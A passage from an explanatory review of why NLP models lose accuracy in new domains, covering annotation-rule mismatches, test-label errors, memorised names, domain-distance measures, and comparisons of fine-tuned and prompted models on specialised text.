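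The drop persists even when datasets share guidelines. OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes rules, yet the model trained on OntoNotes still fell from 79.5 to 65.7 on it. Some of that loss may also come from the labels, because OntoGUM applies the rules in its own way. For example, it does not link "the bed" and "itself" in "the bed itself". Porada and colleagues stress that their evidence is a correlation, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss comes from differences in the rules and how much from poor transfer.

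Different annotation rules can also change which model scores higher. Of two models trained on OntoNotes, one scored higher on four of five other collections but lower on LitBank (64.3 against 65.5). LitBank's annotators mark only certain categories, which may have favoured the other model because it generally marks fewer expressions.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) still finds that differing definitions confound tests of generalisation. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a tagger of personal information had an F1 of 86.4 on its development data but 42.5 on new judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, although its training data included court cases. The labels for the new judgments used the tagger's own categories, while those for the older cases had been converted from a different scheme. The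 paper suggests that this mismatch was the main cause of the drop, followed by the type of document and a shortage of training data, but it did not test these explanations separately.

### Mapping and filtering labels

Making two sets of labels comparable starts with reading both guidelines and listing the differences. If one scheme is finer than the other, merging categories may be enough. *Beyond Boundaries* (2024) investigated why taggers trained on either CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes did so badly at finding locations in the other. "New Zealand" and "Minnesota" are locations in CoNLL-2003, but OntoNotes has a separate category for countries and states. Merging that category with the OntoNotes location category would remove most of the conflict. Splitting the CoNLL-2003 category is harder, because someone would have to decide which locations are countries or states.

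Such conflicts aren't always obvious from the guidelines. *Beyond Boundaries* searched for them by training a tagger on one dataset and running it on others with similar categories. The paper then looked for names, such as "Belgium", that appear in both datasets but receive different labels.

If only one labeling scheme includes a category, the tester can filter it out, as Naik and Rosé did with hypothetical and negated events in the news labels. If the extra category is in the target labels, the tester should remove its items from the correct answers and ignore the model's marks on them. Otherwise, a correct mark on a removed item would count as a false alarm. Filtering is not always possible, because it can be unclear whether a case belongs to the category.

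Datasets can also disagree about where a phrase begins and ends. For example, biomedical annotators differ over whether a disease name includes the adjective before it. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (2024) warns that the boundaries a tool learned in training may differ considerably from those in the test data. Scoring the same output twice, once requiring exact matches and once accepting overlaps, quickly indicates how much this matters. A much higher score with overlaps suggests that the model found the right names but drew the boundaries differently.

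The most direct test is to relabel some target documents under the source guidelines and score the same predictions against both sets of labels. The text and the model stay the same, so the difference in score comes from the labels. Both scores are worth reporting, because the score under the source guidelines is better evidence of transfer, while the score under the target guidelines is what a user who needs the target's definition will get.

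With a prompted model, it may be possible to put the annotation rules in the prompt. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that this raised F1. It attributes the models' earlier shortfall mainly to benchmark conventions they had not been given, rather than to a lack of knowledge.

### How much the medical labels could explain

The news tagger's low recall on medical text is partly due to different labeling rules. Naik and colleagues added long-term states and habitual actions to the medical labels, while the news rules exclude habits and allow states only in certain cases, such as when the text gives a time for them or describes them as changing. For conversations, they also added rules for repeated instructions and for hypothetical events that doctors mention while thinking aloud.

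The published totals don't separate these events from the rest, but a calculation can bound their effect. Suppose they make up a share q of all events and the tagger missed every one. Its recall on the other events in clinical notes would then be 55.9 / (1 − q), which is 62% if q is 10% and 70% if q is 20%. For recall on the other events to match the 86.0 that the tagger reached on news, q would have to be 35% in clinical notes and 26% in conversations.

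The effect is probably smaller than this, because the tagger is unlikely to have missed all of these events. Habits often involve ordinary verbs such as "take", which a tagger trained on news might well mark. The version trained on reweighted news sentences did better than the others on long-term states, so it must have found some of them. A change of definition could explain a noticeable part of the lost recall, but it could explain all of it only if a very large share of the events were new.

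Difficulty is harder to rule out. The medical collections contain only test documents, so their target drop is unknown. But the 45 clinical notes contain more than twice as many events as the news test set, so someone could train a tagger on 30 notes, test it on the other 15, and repeat with different splits until every note had been in the test set. Because 30 notes is a small training set, this would probably understate the target drop.

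### Errors in the test labels

Annotators also make mistakes, which can lower a score even when the labelling rules are the same. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) changed 457 labels in the English test set of CoNLL-2003 and repaired dozens of wrongly divided sentences and words, including a break that had cut "National Basketball Association" in two. They then retested three leading taggers trained on the original, uncorrected data. The taggers' F1 scores rose from 93.6 to 96.0, from 94.4 to 97.1 and from 93.9 to 96.5. Between 37% and 48% of each tagger's shortfall from a perfect score had come from errors in the test set.

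Label errors can look like a domain effect if they are more common in some texts than in others. On articles written in full sentences, the three taggers scored between 3.7 and 4.9 points lower on economic news than on world events with the original labels. With corrected labels, the gap was between 2.3 and 3.6 points, and for one tagger it halved. Economic news was still harder, but label errors had exaggerated the difference.

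Random errors in a test set affect the target-trained and transferred models alike, so they have little effect on the target drop. Consistent errors can increase the drop, because a model trained on the target learns to repeat them. For example, in 41 sports fixtures in CoNLL-2003, such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", the annotators labelled the second team as a location, and they did the same throughout the training data. A tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 can learn this error, while one trained elsewhere would lose points for correctly labelling the team as an organisation.

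Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend on what counts as an error. *CrossWeigh* (2019) kept the original guidelines and corrected 186 (5.4%) of the test sentences. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) found that about 10% of names were wrong or missing, but it sampled only sentences where versions of the dataset disagreed, so the overall rate should be lower.

Some label corrections are changes to the annotation rules. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined 200 names whose labels differed between the original test set and a cleaned version, and attributed 80% of the differences to updated guidelines. Under the original guidelines, "Japan" is a location even when it means the national football team, but one revision labelled it an organisation. Rueda and colleagues kept the original rule so that the test labels would still match the training data. A test set with revised rules would penalise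 models that had learned the old ones, so checking which rules changed is worthwhile before using it to measure transfer.

For a new target, a tester can estimate the effect of label errors by asking an annotator to recheck a sample of cases without revealing which answer came from the model. The sample should include cases where the model and the label agree as well as cases where they disagree. If the annotator rechecks only disagreements, corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it, because the recheck misses cases where the model and the label share the same wrong answer.

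## Finding what in the text causes the loss

If a model still loses points after a tester has allowed for test difficulty and labelling rules, the cause is probably some difference between the target text and the training text. The remedy depends on the difference. A list of drug names may help a tagger that misses unfamiliar drugs, but it won't help one that fails because the notes are all in lower case.

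### Sorting the errors

The tester can sort the test items into groups and calculate recall for each group in both the source and target domains. A group with low recall in both is hard in either domain, so it doesn't explain the drop. If a group's recall is low only in the target domain, the tester next changes the suspected cause, keeps everything else the same, and scores the model again.

| Sort items by | Compare | Change only this |
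|---|---|---|
| Presence in the training data | Names the model has and hasn't seen | Swap seen names for unseen names of the same type |
| Familiarity of nearby words | Items among common and among unfamiliar words | Replace unfamiliar words with common synonyms |
| Sentence form | Full sentences, headlines, tables, speech | Rewrite table rows as sentences, or put news in lower case |
| Label type | People, places, organisations | Give the source test set the target's mix of types |

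Sorting errors by kind also helps. Rueda and colleagues divided the errors of their three taggers on CoNLL-2003 into missed names, false alarms, names with the wrong boundaries and names with the wrong type. Boundary errors made up about 39% of the total and missed names only about 11%. For example, all three taggers treated "UK Department of Transport" as one name where the annotators had marked two, an error that more vocabulary would not fix.

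Recall can fall in a new domain because more items belong to a difficult group, or because recall falls within the groups. If u is the share of items that the model has not seen in training, then:

recall = u × (recall on unseen items) + (1 − u) × (recall on seen items)

### Memorised names

In "Shares in Siemens fell 3%", the words around the name show that Siemens is a company. A tagger may never learn to use those words if "Siemens" was always labeled as a company in the training articles, because it can get the right answer from the name alone. It will then score well on text full of familiar names but miss companies that the training articles never mentioned.

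Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, measured how much the taggers of that time depended on familiar names. They trained three taggers on English collections ranging from newswire to tweets, and scored names seen in training separately from unseen ones. One tagger, Stanford NER, was a widely used statistical system that predates pretrained language models. When trained and tested on the same collection, it averaged an F1 of 83.8 on seen names and 48.1 on unseen ones.

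They then trained the taggers on the newswire part of OntoNotes and tested them on other collections. The table gives the results for Stanford NER. The last column shows its recall when the training data came from the same collection as the test data.

| Test text | Precision | Recall | Recall with training data from that collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes newswire | 84.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| OntoNotes broadcast conversation | 72.7 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
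| OntoNotes weblogs | 63.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| OntoNotes phone calls | 65.1 | 60.1 | 44.6 |
| CoNLL-2003 news | 68.0 | 44.1 | 85.4 |
| MSM 2013 tweets | 49.2 | 32.2 | 60.7 |
| ACE phone calls | 35.9 | 22.5 | 39.6 |
| ACE broadcast news | 0 | 0 | 33.9 |

Recall was lower on the Reuters articles in CoNLL-2003 than on the OntoNotes phone calls, although the training data was also news, partly because the articles mention different names. The OntoNotes articles contained only 35% of the name occurrences in the Reuters articles. The two collections also follow different annotation rules. Names overlap even less between Twitter collections, none of which contained more than 16% of the name occurrences in another.

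New names do not explain the whole drop on the OntoNotes phone calls. On newswire, Stanford NER found 94.0% of the names it had seen in training and 65.8% of the new ones. At those rates, it would have found 65.8% of the names in the phone calls even if all of them had been new. It found only 60.1%, and its recall on names it had seen in training fell to 62.9%. The news tagger in the medical experiment also lost accuracy on familiar words.

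Averaged over all 18 target collections, the news-trained Stanford NER had a recall of about 45% on both seen and unseen names. With training data from the same collection, recall on seen names averaged 78%, which means that much of the benefit of having seen a name in training disappeared in the new domain. A tester who looked only at the gap between seen and unseen names would miss this loss and might conclude that memorisation was not a problem.

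Augenstein and colleagues also built a tagger that only memorises, giving each string the label it had most often in training. They suggest using it to choose training data. If it scores better on the target when trained on news than when trained on the target's own data, a real tagger should too. By their published scores, this rule was right for Stanford NER on 15 of the 18 collections. It was badly wrong on OntoNotes broadcast news, where training on newswire instead of broadcast news raised the memorising tagger's F1 from 23.6 to 30.6 but lowered Stanford NER's from 85.8 to 47.9.

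### What newer taggers still miss

The gap between seen and unseen names is much smaller in recent systems. The table compares Stanford NER with the three taggers that Rueda and colleagues tested in 2024, all trained on CoNLL-2003 and scored on its original test labels.

| Tagger | Recall on seen names | Recall on unseen names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford NER | 94.1 | 79.1 | 15.0 |
| XLM-R FLERT | 96.5 | 92.4 | 4.1 |
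| LUKE | 96.9 | 91.9 | 5.0 |
| ASP-T0-3B | 96.4 | 91.6 | 4.8 |

Most of the improvement was on unseen names, where recall rose by about 13 points, compared with two or three on seen names. The comparison between older and newer taggers is rough because the newer ones also had to find a fourth category, miscellaneous names. Their pretraining data may also have included the test articles, so names absent from the labelled training set weren't necessarily new to them.

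Even with corrected test labels, the newer taggers missed about 1% of seen names and 5% to 6% of unseen ones. These results are in-domain, so they don't show how large the difference would be on clinical notes or phone calls.

### Unseen spellings in Japanese

The same problem affects tasks other than finding names. Higashiyama and Utiyama (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation on Lexical Normalization*, fine-tuned models to convert informal Japanese spellings into standard ones, such as ついった into ツイッター ("Twitter"). Their 21,402 sentences came from 14 domains, including recipes, reviews and transcribed conversations. The training data included all 14 domains, so the study compares domains but does not test transfer to a held-out one.

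For each domain, they calculated the share of non-standard forms in the test set that were absent from the training set, which ranged from 17% to 69%. This share had a correlation of −0.78 with the domain's F0.5 (an F-score that gives precision more weight than recall), averaged over three models. F0.5 was below 0.7 in all four domains where more than half the forms were unseen, and above 0.7 in nine of the other ten.

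The hardest domain was a collection of typing errors from Wikipedia's edit history, where 69% of the forms were unseen and recall was between 0.10 and 0.28. Leaving it out only changes the correlation to −0.74, so this one extreme case does not explain the result. But with only 14 domains, the 95% interval for the original correlation is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.43.

The published error counts also make it possible to calculate recall on seen and unseen forms, using the validation set for all domains together:

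| Model | Recall on seen forms | Recall on unseen forms |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 82% | 28% |
| T5-large | 78% | 26% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 83% | 46% |

Sarashina2.2-3B, a Japanese language model about ten times the size of DeBERTa-large, had the best overall recall. Nearly all of its advantage over DeBERTa-large came from unseen forms.

### Capital letters, tables and syntax

By looking at the text, Augenstein and colleagues worked out that Stanford NER found nothing in ACE broadcast news because the names in that collection are all in lower case. The training articles capitalised names, and the tagger apparently relied on the capitals. Converting the newswire test set to lower case and scoring the tagger again would test this directly. If recall fell sharply there too, the fix would be to restore the capitals or to train on lower-case text as well.

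Unusual capitalisation still causes errors in newer taggers. In the headline phrase "CITY OF HARTFORD", all three 2024 systems marked the whole phrase as a location instead of just "HARTFORD". Some also missed "world wide web" in lower case.

Document layout can matter too, but its effect depends on the topic. Rueda and colleagues separated articles written in full sentences from data reports, which contain only a title and text taken from tables. These are the F1 scores with corrected labels:

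| Tagger | Economy articles | Economy data reports | Sports articles | Sports data reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R FLERT | 93.6 | 78.4 | 95.0 | 97.7 |
| LUKE | 95.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| ASP-T0-3B | 95.3 | 81.9 | 93.3 | 98.0 |

All three taggers did much worse on economic tables than on economic articles, but better on sports tables than on sports articles, so the table format can't be the whole cause. Economic tables contain many obscure names, such as the ship "Algoa Day", with no sentence to show what they refer to. They also capitalise ordinary words such as "Wheat". A tester could put the same names into full sentences to see whether context helps. The test set has only 14 economic data reports, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

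Speech differs from news in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Structure is probably not the only cause of the low recall on ACE phone calls, because the same tagger found 60% of the names in the OntoNotes calls and only 22% in the ACE ones. Annotation rules may explain part of that difference, since the OntoNotes calls follow the same rules as the training articles and the ACE calls do not.

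Syntax is equally hard to isolate in biomedical text. When Dredze and colleagues tested a parser trained on newspaper text on biomedical text, most of its extra errors were in noun phrases, many of which contained unfamiliar words. Replacing the technical nouns with common ones while keeping the structure of each phrase would help separate the effects of vocabulary and syntax. If the errors remained, structure or annotation rules would be the more likely explanation.

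### Where a summary comes from

Models can also learn where in a document the relevant text tends to be. In *Exploring Domain Shift in Extractive Text Summarization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a separate version of a summariser on each of ten news publications and tested every version on all ten. The summariser selects whole sentences from an article. Their measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

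In all 90 transfers, the summariser scored lower than one trained on the target publication. The drop ranged from 0.01 to 8.63 points and averaged 1.9. The summariser was not a pretrained language model, so current systems may lose more or less than this.

The largest drop came from training on *The Guardian* and testing on CNN. The drop was only 0.80 in the opposite direction. The position of important sentences may be one reason. Copying the opening sentences scores 35.6 on CNN but only 21.7 on *The Guardian*, so a summariser trained on *The Guardian* is less likely to learn to favour the opening.

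Wang and colleagues also trained one summariser on five publications together. Fox News summaries use the first sentence unusually often, and the summariser learned from them to pick the first sentence too often for the other four publications. Adding a tag that identified the publication reduced this bias, especially on CNN and Mashable, but raised the average score across all five by only 0.16 points.

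### Measuring the distance between domains

A tester can measure how much the target text differs from the training text without any labels for the target documents. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) groups the measures into three families. Geometric measures treat each domain as a vector, for example of word frequencies, and calculate the distance or angle between vectors. Information-theoretic measures compare probability distributions. Higher-order measures compare finer statistical properties of the text's representations, or test how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart.

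Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common information-theoretic measure. It builds on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two word distributions A and B by summing over all words:

D(A‖B) = Σ a × log(a / b)

Here a and b are the probabilities of a word in A and B. As *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes, this is undefined if a word occurs in A but never in B, which happens constantly with real text. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

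JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for domains with no words in common. Suppose that news and clinical notes use only four words:

| Word | News (P) | Notes (Q) | Average (M) | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reported | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.031 |
| pain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| shares | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
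| edema | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

For "shares", the news half contributes ½ × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.125), or 0.125, and the notes half contributes nothing. Words that occur in only one domain account for most of the distance. "Pain" adds nothing because it is equally common in both, even if annotators label it as an event only in the notes. Word order doesn't affect the distance either.

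Sample size affects the measured distance between the source and target text, because a rare word can easily be missing from a small sample. The samples should therefore be the same size. The distance between two random halves of the source text, each as large as the target sample, gives a useful baseline.

### How well distance predicts the loss

Calderon and colleagues calculated Jensen-Shannon divergence for every pair of domains in their benchmark, using the 10,000 most frequent words and leaving out very common ones such as "the". They then compared it with the source and target drops. These are averages over their fine-tuned models:

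| Task | Average distance | Average drop | Rank correlation with source drop | Rank correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.32 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.27 | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Question writing | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
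| Title writing | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Distance between domains helped predict the drop for the two sentiment tasks, where the drops were largest, but was almost useless for question answering. Distances also can't be compared between tasks. The question-answering domains were further apart on average than the aspect-based sentiment domains, but their average drop was 0.6 points, compared with 23. For prompted models, the correlation between distance and target drop ranged from −0.08 to 0.26.

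Distance tracks the target drop better than the source drop in every task, which makes sense because the source drop also depends on how hard the target is. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why performance fell ten times as much from *The Guardian* to CNN as in the reverse direction.

Other measures may do somewhat better. Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 of them on 130 transfers in part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. Higher-order measures calculated from a language model's representations predicted the drop best, but simple word distributions were still reliable. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that this reliability does not extend to every task.

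Distance can also help in choosing text for further pretraining. *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data* (Dai, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary BERT with five versions further pretrained on specialised text, using 12 tasks. The change in score correlated with the similarity between the pretraining text and the task's text. The correlation was 0.52 when similarity was based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.48 when it was based on perplexity (how poorly a simple language model built from one text predicts another), and 0.44 when it was the share of the task's vocabulary that the pretraining text covered. These correlations describe the benefit of further pretraining, so they don't indicate how much a model would lose in a new domain.

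### From correlation to cause

A correlation between unfamiliar text and low scores doesn't show that the unfamiliarity causes them. For Japanese typing errors, for example, the share of unseen forms and each model's overall recall on seen and unseen forms give an expected recall of between 43% and 58%. Actual recall was between 10% and 28%, so typing errors must also be harder for some other reason. They may follow fewer patterns than deliberate informal spellings.

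Comparing seen and unseen items within one domain is better evidence, but the two groups can still differ in other ways. Unseen names tend to be rare, and writers may use them in less helpful contexts or in tables. A tester can remove this difference in context by replacing some seen names with unseen names of the same type in the same sentences. The tester also needs to replace other seen names with different seen names, because any swap can make a sentence odd. If recall falls only with the unseen names, their unfamiliarity is the likely cause.

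The tester can also train one version of the model on extra sentences from the target domain that contain the missing forms, and another on as many sentences from that domain without them. If both versions improve equally on a fresh test set, the benefit comes from more exposure to the domain, and a list of the missing words would probably not give the same improvement.

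## What larger and prompted models have changed

A network trained only on labelled news learns nothing about words missing from that news, such as "appendectomy". A pretrained network's training text probably included the word, in sentences where "surgery" or "operation" would also fit, so the network can represent all three similarly. If it is then trained on the labelled news to mark "surgery" as an event, it may mark "appendectomy" too. Broad pretraining should therefore reduce the drop in performance in a new domain, because fewer of the domain's words and sentence forms are new to the model.

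Fine-tuning on a single domain can bring back some of the out-of-domain degradation, because it doesn't penalise changes that cause errors in other domains. Models trained this way often learn shortcuts, according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). For example, a tagger fine-tuned on news may depend on capital letters, even though the pretrained network could also have used the surrounding words. A prompted model avoids this risk because its weights don't change, but it has to get the labelling rules from the prompt.

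### Pretrained models against earlier ones

BERT and RoBERTa lost much less performance in new domains than earlier networks did. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) split or paired seven datasets to train each model on one kind of text and test it on another.

The table compares two pretrained models with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Each cell gives the score on the target, then the target drop, which is calculated from the published scores. In the first two rows, the score is the correlation (times 100) between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. In the last two, it is accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

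| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Video captions | 38.3, 47.6 | 89.5, 2.9 | 94.3, 0.6 |
| News headlines | News paraphrases | −1.9, 48.6 | 69.9, 8.9 | 75.5, 11.3 |
| Short expert reviews | Long amateur reviews | 78.0, 11.9 | 87.5, 4.3 | 92.8, 1.5 |
| Long amateur reviews | Short expert reviews | 63.7, 23.8 | 87.6, 4.3 | 91.0, 4.6 |

When trained on headlines, the LSTM failed on the paraphrases, while RoBERTa kept most of its accuracy. Although both collections are news, RoBERTa still scored 11 points below a version trained on the paraphrases.

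Some of the drops that Hendrycks and colleagues report come from harder tests. A reading comprehension system without pretraining, trained on CNN articles, scored 9.3 points lower on the *Daily Mail* than on CNN, and BERT Base scored 6.6 points lower. Compared with the same systems trained on the *Daily Mail*, the drops were 1.1 and 1.5 points, so the *Daily Mail* questions were harder for both systems and pretraining made little difference to the transfer itself.

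The experiments only partly explain why pretraining helps. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller drops in performance out of domain. RoBERTa did better than BERT Large, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was trained on more text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, an older set of word representations that transferred badly, was trained on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the task of predicting missing words may both matter, but their evidence comes mostly from image models.

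### Models against people

People also lose accuracy on unfamiliar tests, so their scores give a rough idea of how much of a model's drop comes from harder tests. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and scored them on 15 datasets from other domains. They also gave human annotators instructions and a few source examples, and had them label 1,000 items from each of the 15 datasets.

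| | GLUE | Other domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| ELECTRA-large, the best model | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |

The best model scored higher than people on the usual test but lower than them on the others. People's scores also dropped on those other tests, by about half as many points as the model's, so perhaps half of the model's drop came from harder tests or different labels.

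Nearly half of the remaining gap between people and ELECTRA-large comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which people scored 59.0 and the model scored 37.9. Without that task, people average 83.2 and ELECTRA-large averages 79.9. The model scored slightly higher than people on two of the other seven tasks. The human scores on three tasks were provisional.

The same study tested whether freezing the pretrained weights would protect a model from the narrowing effect of fine-tuning. On natural language inference, training only a new final layer of RoBERTa gave lower scores than ordinary fine-tuning on both source and target. Training the final layer first and then the whole network did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. In this test, at least, fine-tuning the pretrained weights helped performance on the target more than it hurt.

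All of these fine-tuned models date from 2020 or earlier, so the figure of 74.6 describes an earlier generation.

### Harder shifts and the first prompted models

The size of the performance drop in such benchmarks depends heavily on which target datasets researchers pick. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose difficult ones for BOSS, their benchmark in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. For each of five tasks, they picked a large, varied source dataset and three targets that differed from the source and from each other in origin and meaning. They prioritized targets on which a model trained on the source showed the largest drop in performance.

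In sentiment analysis, a T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 on Amazon and 92.7 on IMDb film reviews, but 49.9 on tweets and 47.4 on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to mislead models. Yuan and colleagues kept the tweets and DynaSent in their benchmark and left out IMDb. A benchmark built this way stays useful for longer as models improve, but it exaggerates the drop in performance from an ordinary change of domain, as the comparison of more than 14,000 shifts suggests.

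Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the fine-tuned models and the amount of training. In most shifts, the target score rose more slowly than the in-domain score, so the gap between them widened. In one shift, from ordinary online comments to ones altered to fool an abuse detector, the target score fell as the in-domain score rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models relied more and more on shortcut cues that the altered comments lacked.

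The fine-tuned models were then compared with text-davinci-003, the early GPT-3.5 model that Goldberg also tested. The prompt included solved examples from the source domain. The target columns below show averages over the three target datasets.

| Task | Fine-tuned, source | Fine-tuned, targets | Prompted, source | Prompted, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
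| Abusive comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Inference between sentences | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher than the prompted model on all five source datasets, but the prompted model scored higher on nine of the fifteen targets. On named entities, the prompted model's score barely dropped out of domain, but it was lower than the fine-tuned tagger's on every dataset.

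Yuan and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned T5 with a prompted text-davinci-003 favours the prompted model, because they chose many of the target datasets for being hard for a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned T5 lost little accuracy on the film reviews they left out. They also warn that text-davinci-003's pretraining data may have included some of the target datasets.

The solved examples in the prompt did not seem to limit the model to the source domain. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with examples from the target's training data, the model did worse on seven of ten datasets. A few examples in a prompt may mainly show the model the task and the answer format, whereas thousands of fine-tuning examples also teach it patterns specific to one domain.

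### Does fine-tuning still narrow a model?

Later comparisons give mixed evidence on whether prompting or fine-tuning transfers better, according to *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026). The paper finds more agreement that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of training a model to copy given ones, degrade less than ordinarily fine-tuned models as the test data differ more from the training data.

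*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages to control how far apart the domains were. Fine-tuning was better than examples in the prompt at learning the language the examples came from, but the two were almost equal on increasingly distant languages. The advantage of fine-tuning was mostly in-domain, as in BOSS, though this time fine-tuned models did not fall behind out of domain.

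Fine-tuning on one kind of text can also help with another. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned models with one to two billion parameters on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six datasets held out of training. The models improved on these datasets, though by much less than on the training datasets, and Qwen3-32B did better overall with just four examples in its prompt. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned to estimate hidden quantities in sports scenarios also made smaller errors in healthcare scenarios. The same program generated both sets, so the problems probably differed much less in structure than in topic.

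In the most extensive recent test, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on prompts and answers from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on data from the period, group or region being tested. GPT-4o then judged which of the two answers to each prompt was better.

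The table averages results over the three models. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which was 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Source-trained model lost | Source-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of these comparisons that the source-trained model lost. It is not a 73% fall in accuracy, because a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. The figure is closer to a target drop that counts only which model did better.

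Time made little difference by this measure, although the loss grew with the delay between the training and test prompts. The difference may have been small partly because the target-trained model learned from all months up to the test month, including the months that the other model learned from.

The results for groups and regions are harder to interpret. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet losses were twice as common across groups. Near-copies may explain part of this, because some heavy users send the same template repeatedly. The study split the data by prompt rather than by user, so the target-trained model's training data may have included prompts very similar to those in the test.

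Seegmiller and Preum did not include the models without fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether training on the wrong group harms a model or just helps it less than training on the right one. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest lost about as often as the others. The findings are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' requests and then gains new customers. They provide little evidence about how the leading general models would handle the same change.

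### Leading models on specialised text

Tests from 2026 show that the strongest prompted models can match or beat small fine-tuned ones on some specialised text, even when the small models were fine-tuned on labelled examples from that domain. The clearest case comes from *IntLawNER* (2026), which tested how well models find references to legal sources in texts on international law. The table gives F1 for four of its seven categories.

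| Model | Treaties | Resolutions | Court cases | Soft law (non-binding texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, five examples | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no examples | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Given five examples, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Legal-BERT in all seven categories, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. Scores vary far more between categories than between the two models. An average would hide that even GPT-5.5 scores poorly on soft law, a category whose boundary may be less obvious than that of treaties.

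*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a hospital discharge summary supports a particular diagnosis or procedure. The evidence is often indirect, such as a body mass index of 37 for obesity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did best, each with an F1 of 0.62. Both balanced precision and recall better than a small fine-tuned model did at any threshold.

The F1 of 0.62, which seems poor for models of this class, comes from a deliberately unrepresentative test. Its positive cases are ones that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o3, had both missed. Recall should be higher on ordinary notes, where many diagnoses are stated outright. F1 is also a weak measure here, because 43% of the 823 cases are positive and a program that always answered yes would score 0.60. GPT-5 scored lower, at 0.56, but it accepted 50% of the true cases and only 22% of the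 false ones, which is clearly better than chance.

Removing the prompt's instruction to consider indirect evidence lowered GPT-5's recall from 50% to 24% and also reduced its precision. A low score from a prompted model may therefore reflect missing instructions more than unfamiliar language.

Weaker open models can do much worse than fine-tuned BERT when they are only prompted. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), two fine-tuned BERT models reached an F1 of about 0.84, while the best prompted open-weight model reached only 0.34. After fine-tuning, all eight models with at least 13 billion parameters beat BERT. They could evidently handle the text, so much of the initial gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the detailed labelling scheme. The study did not include any leading closed models.

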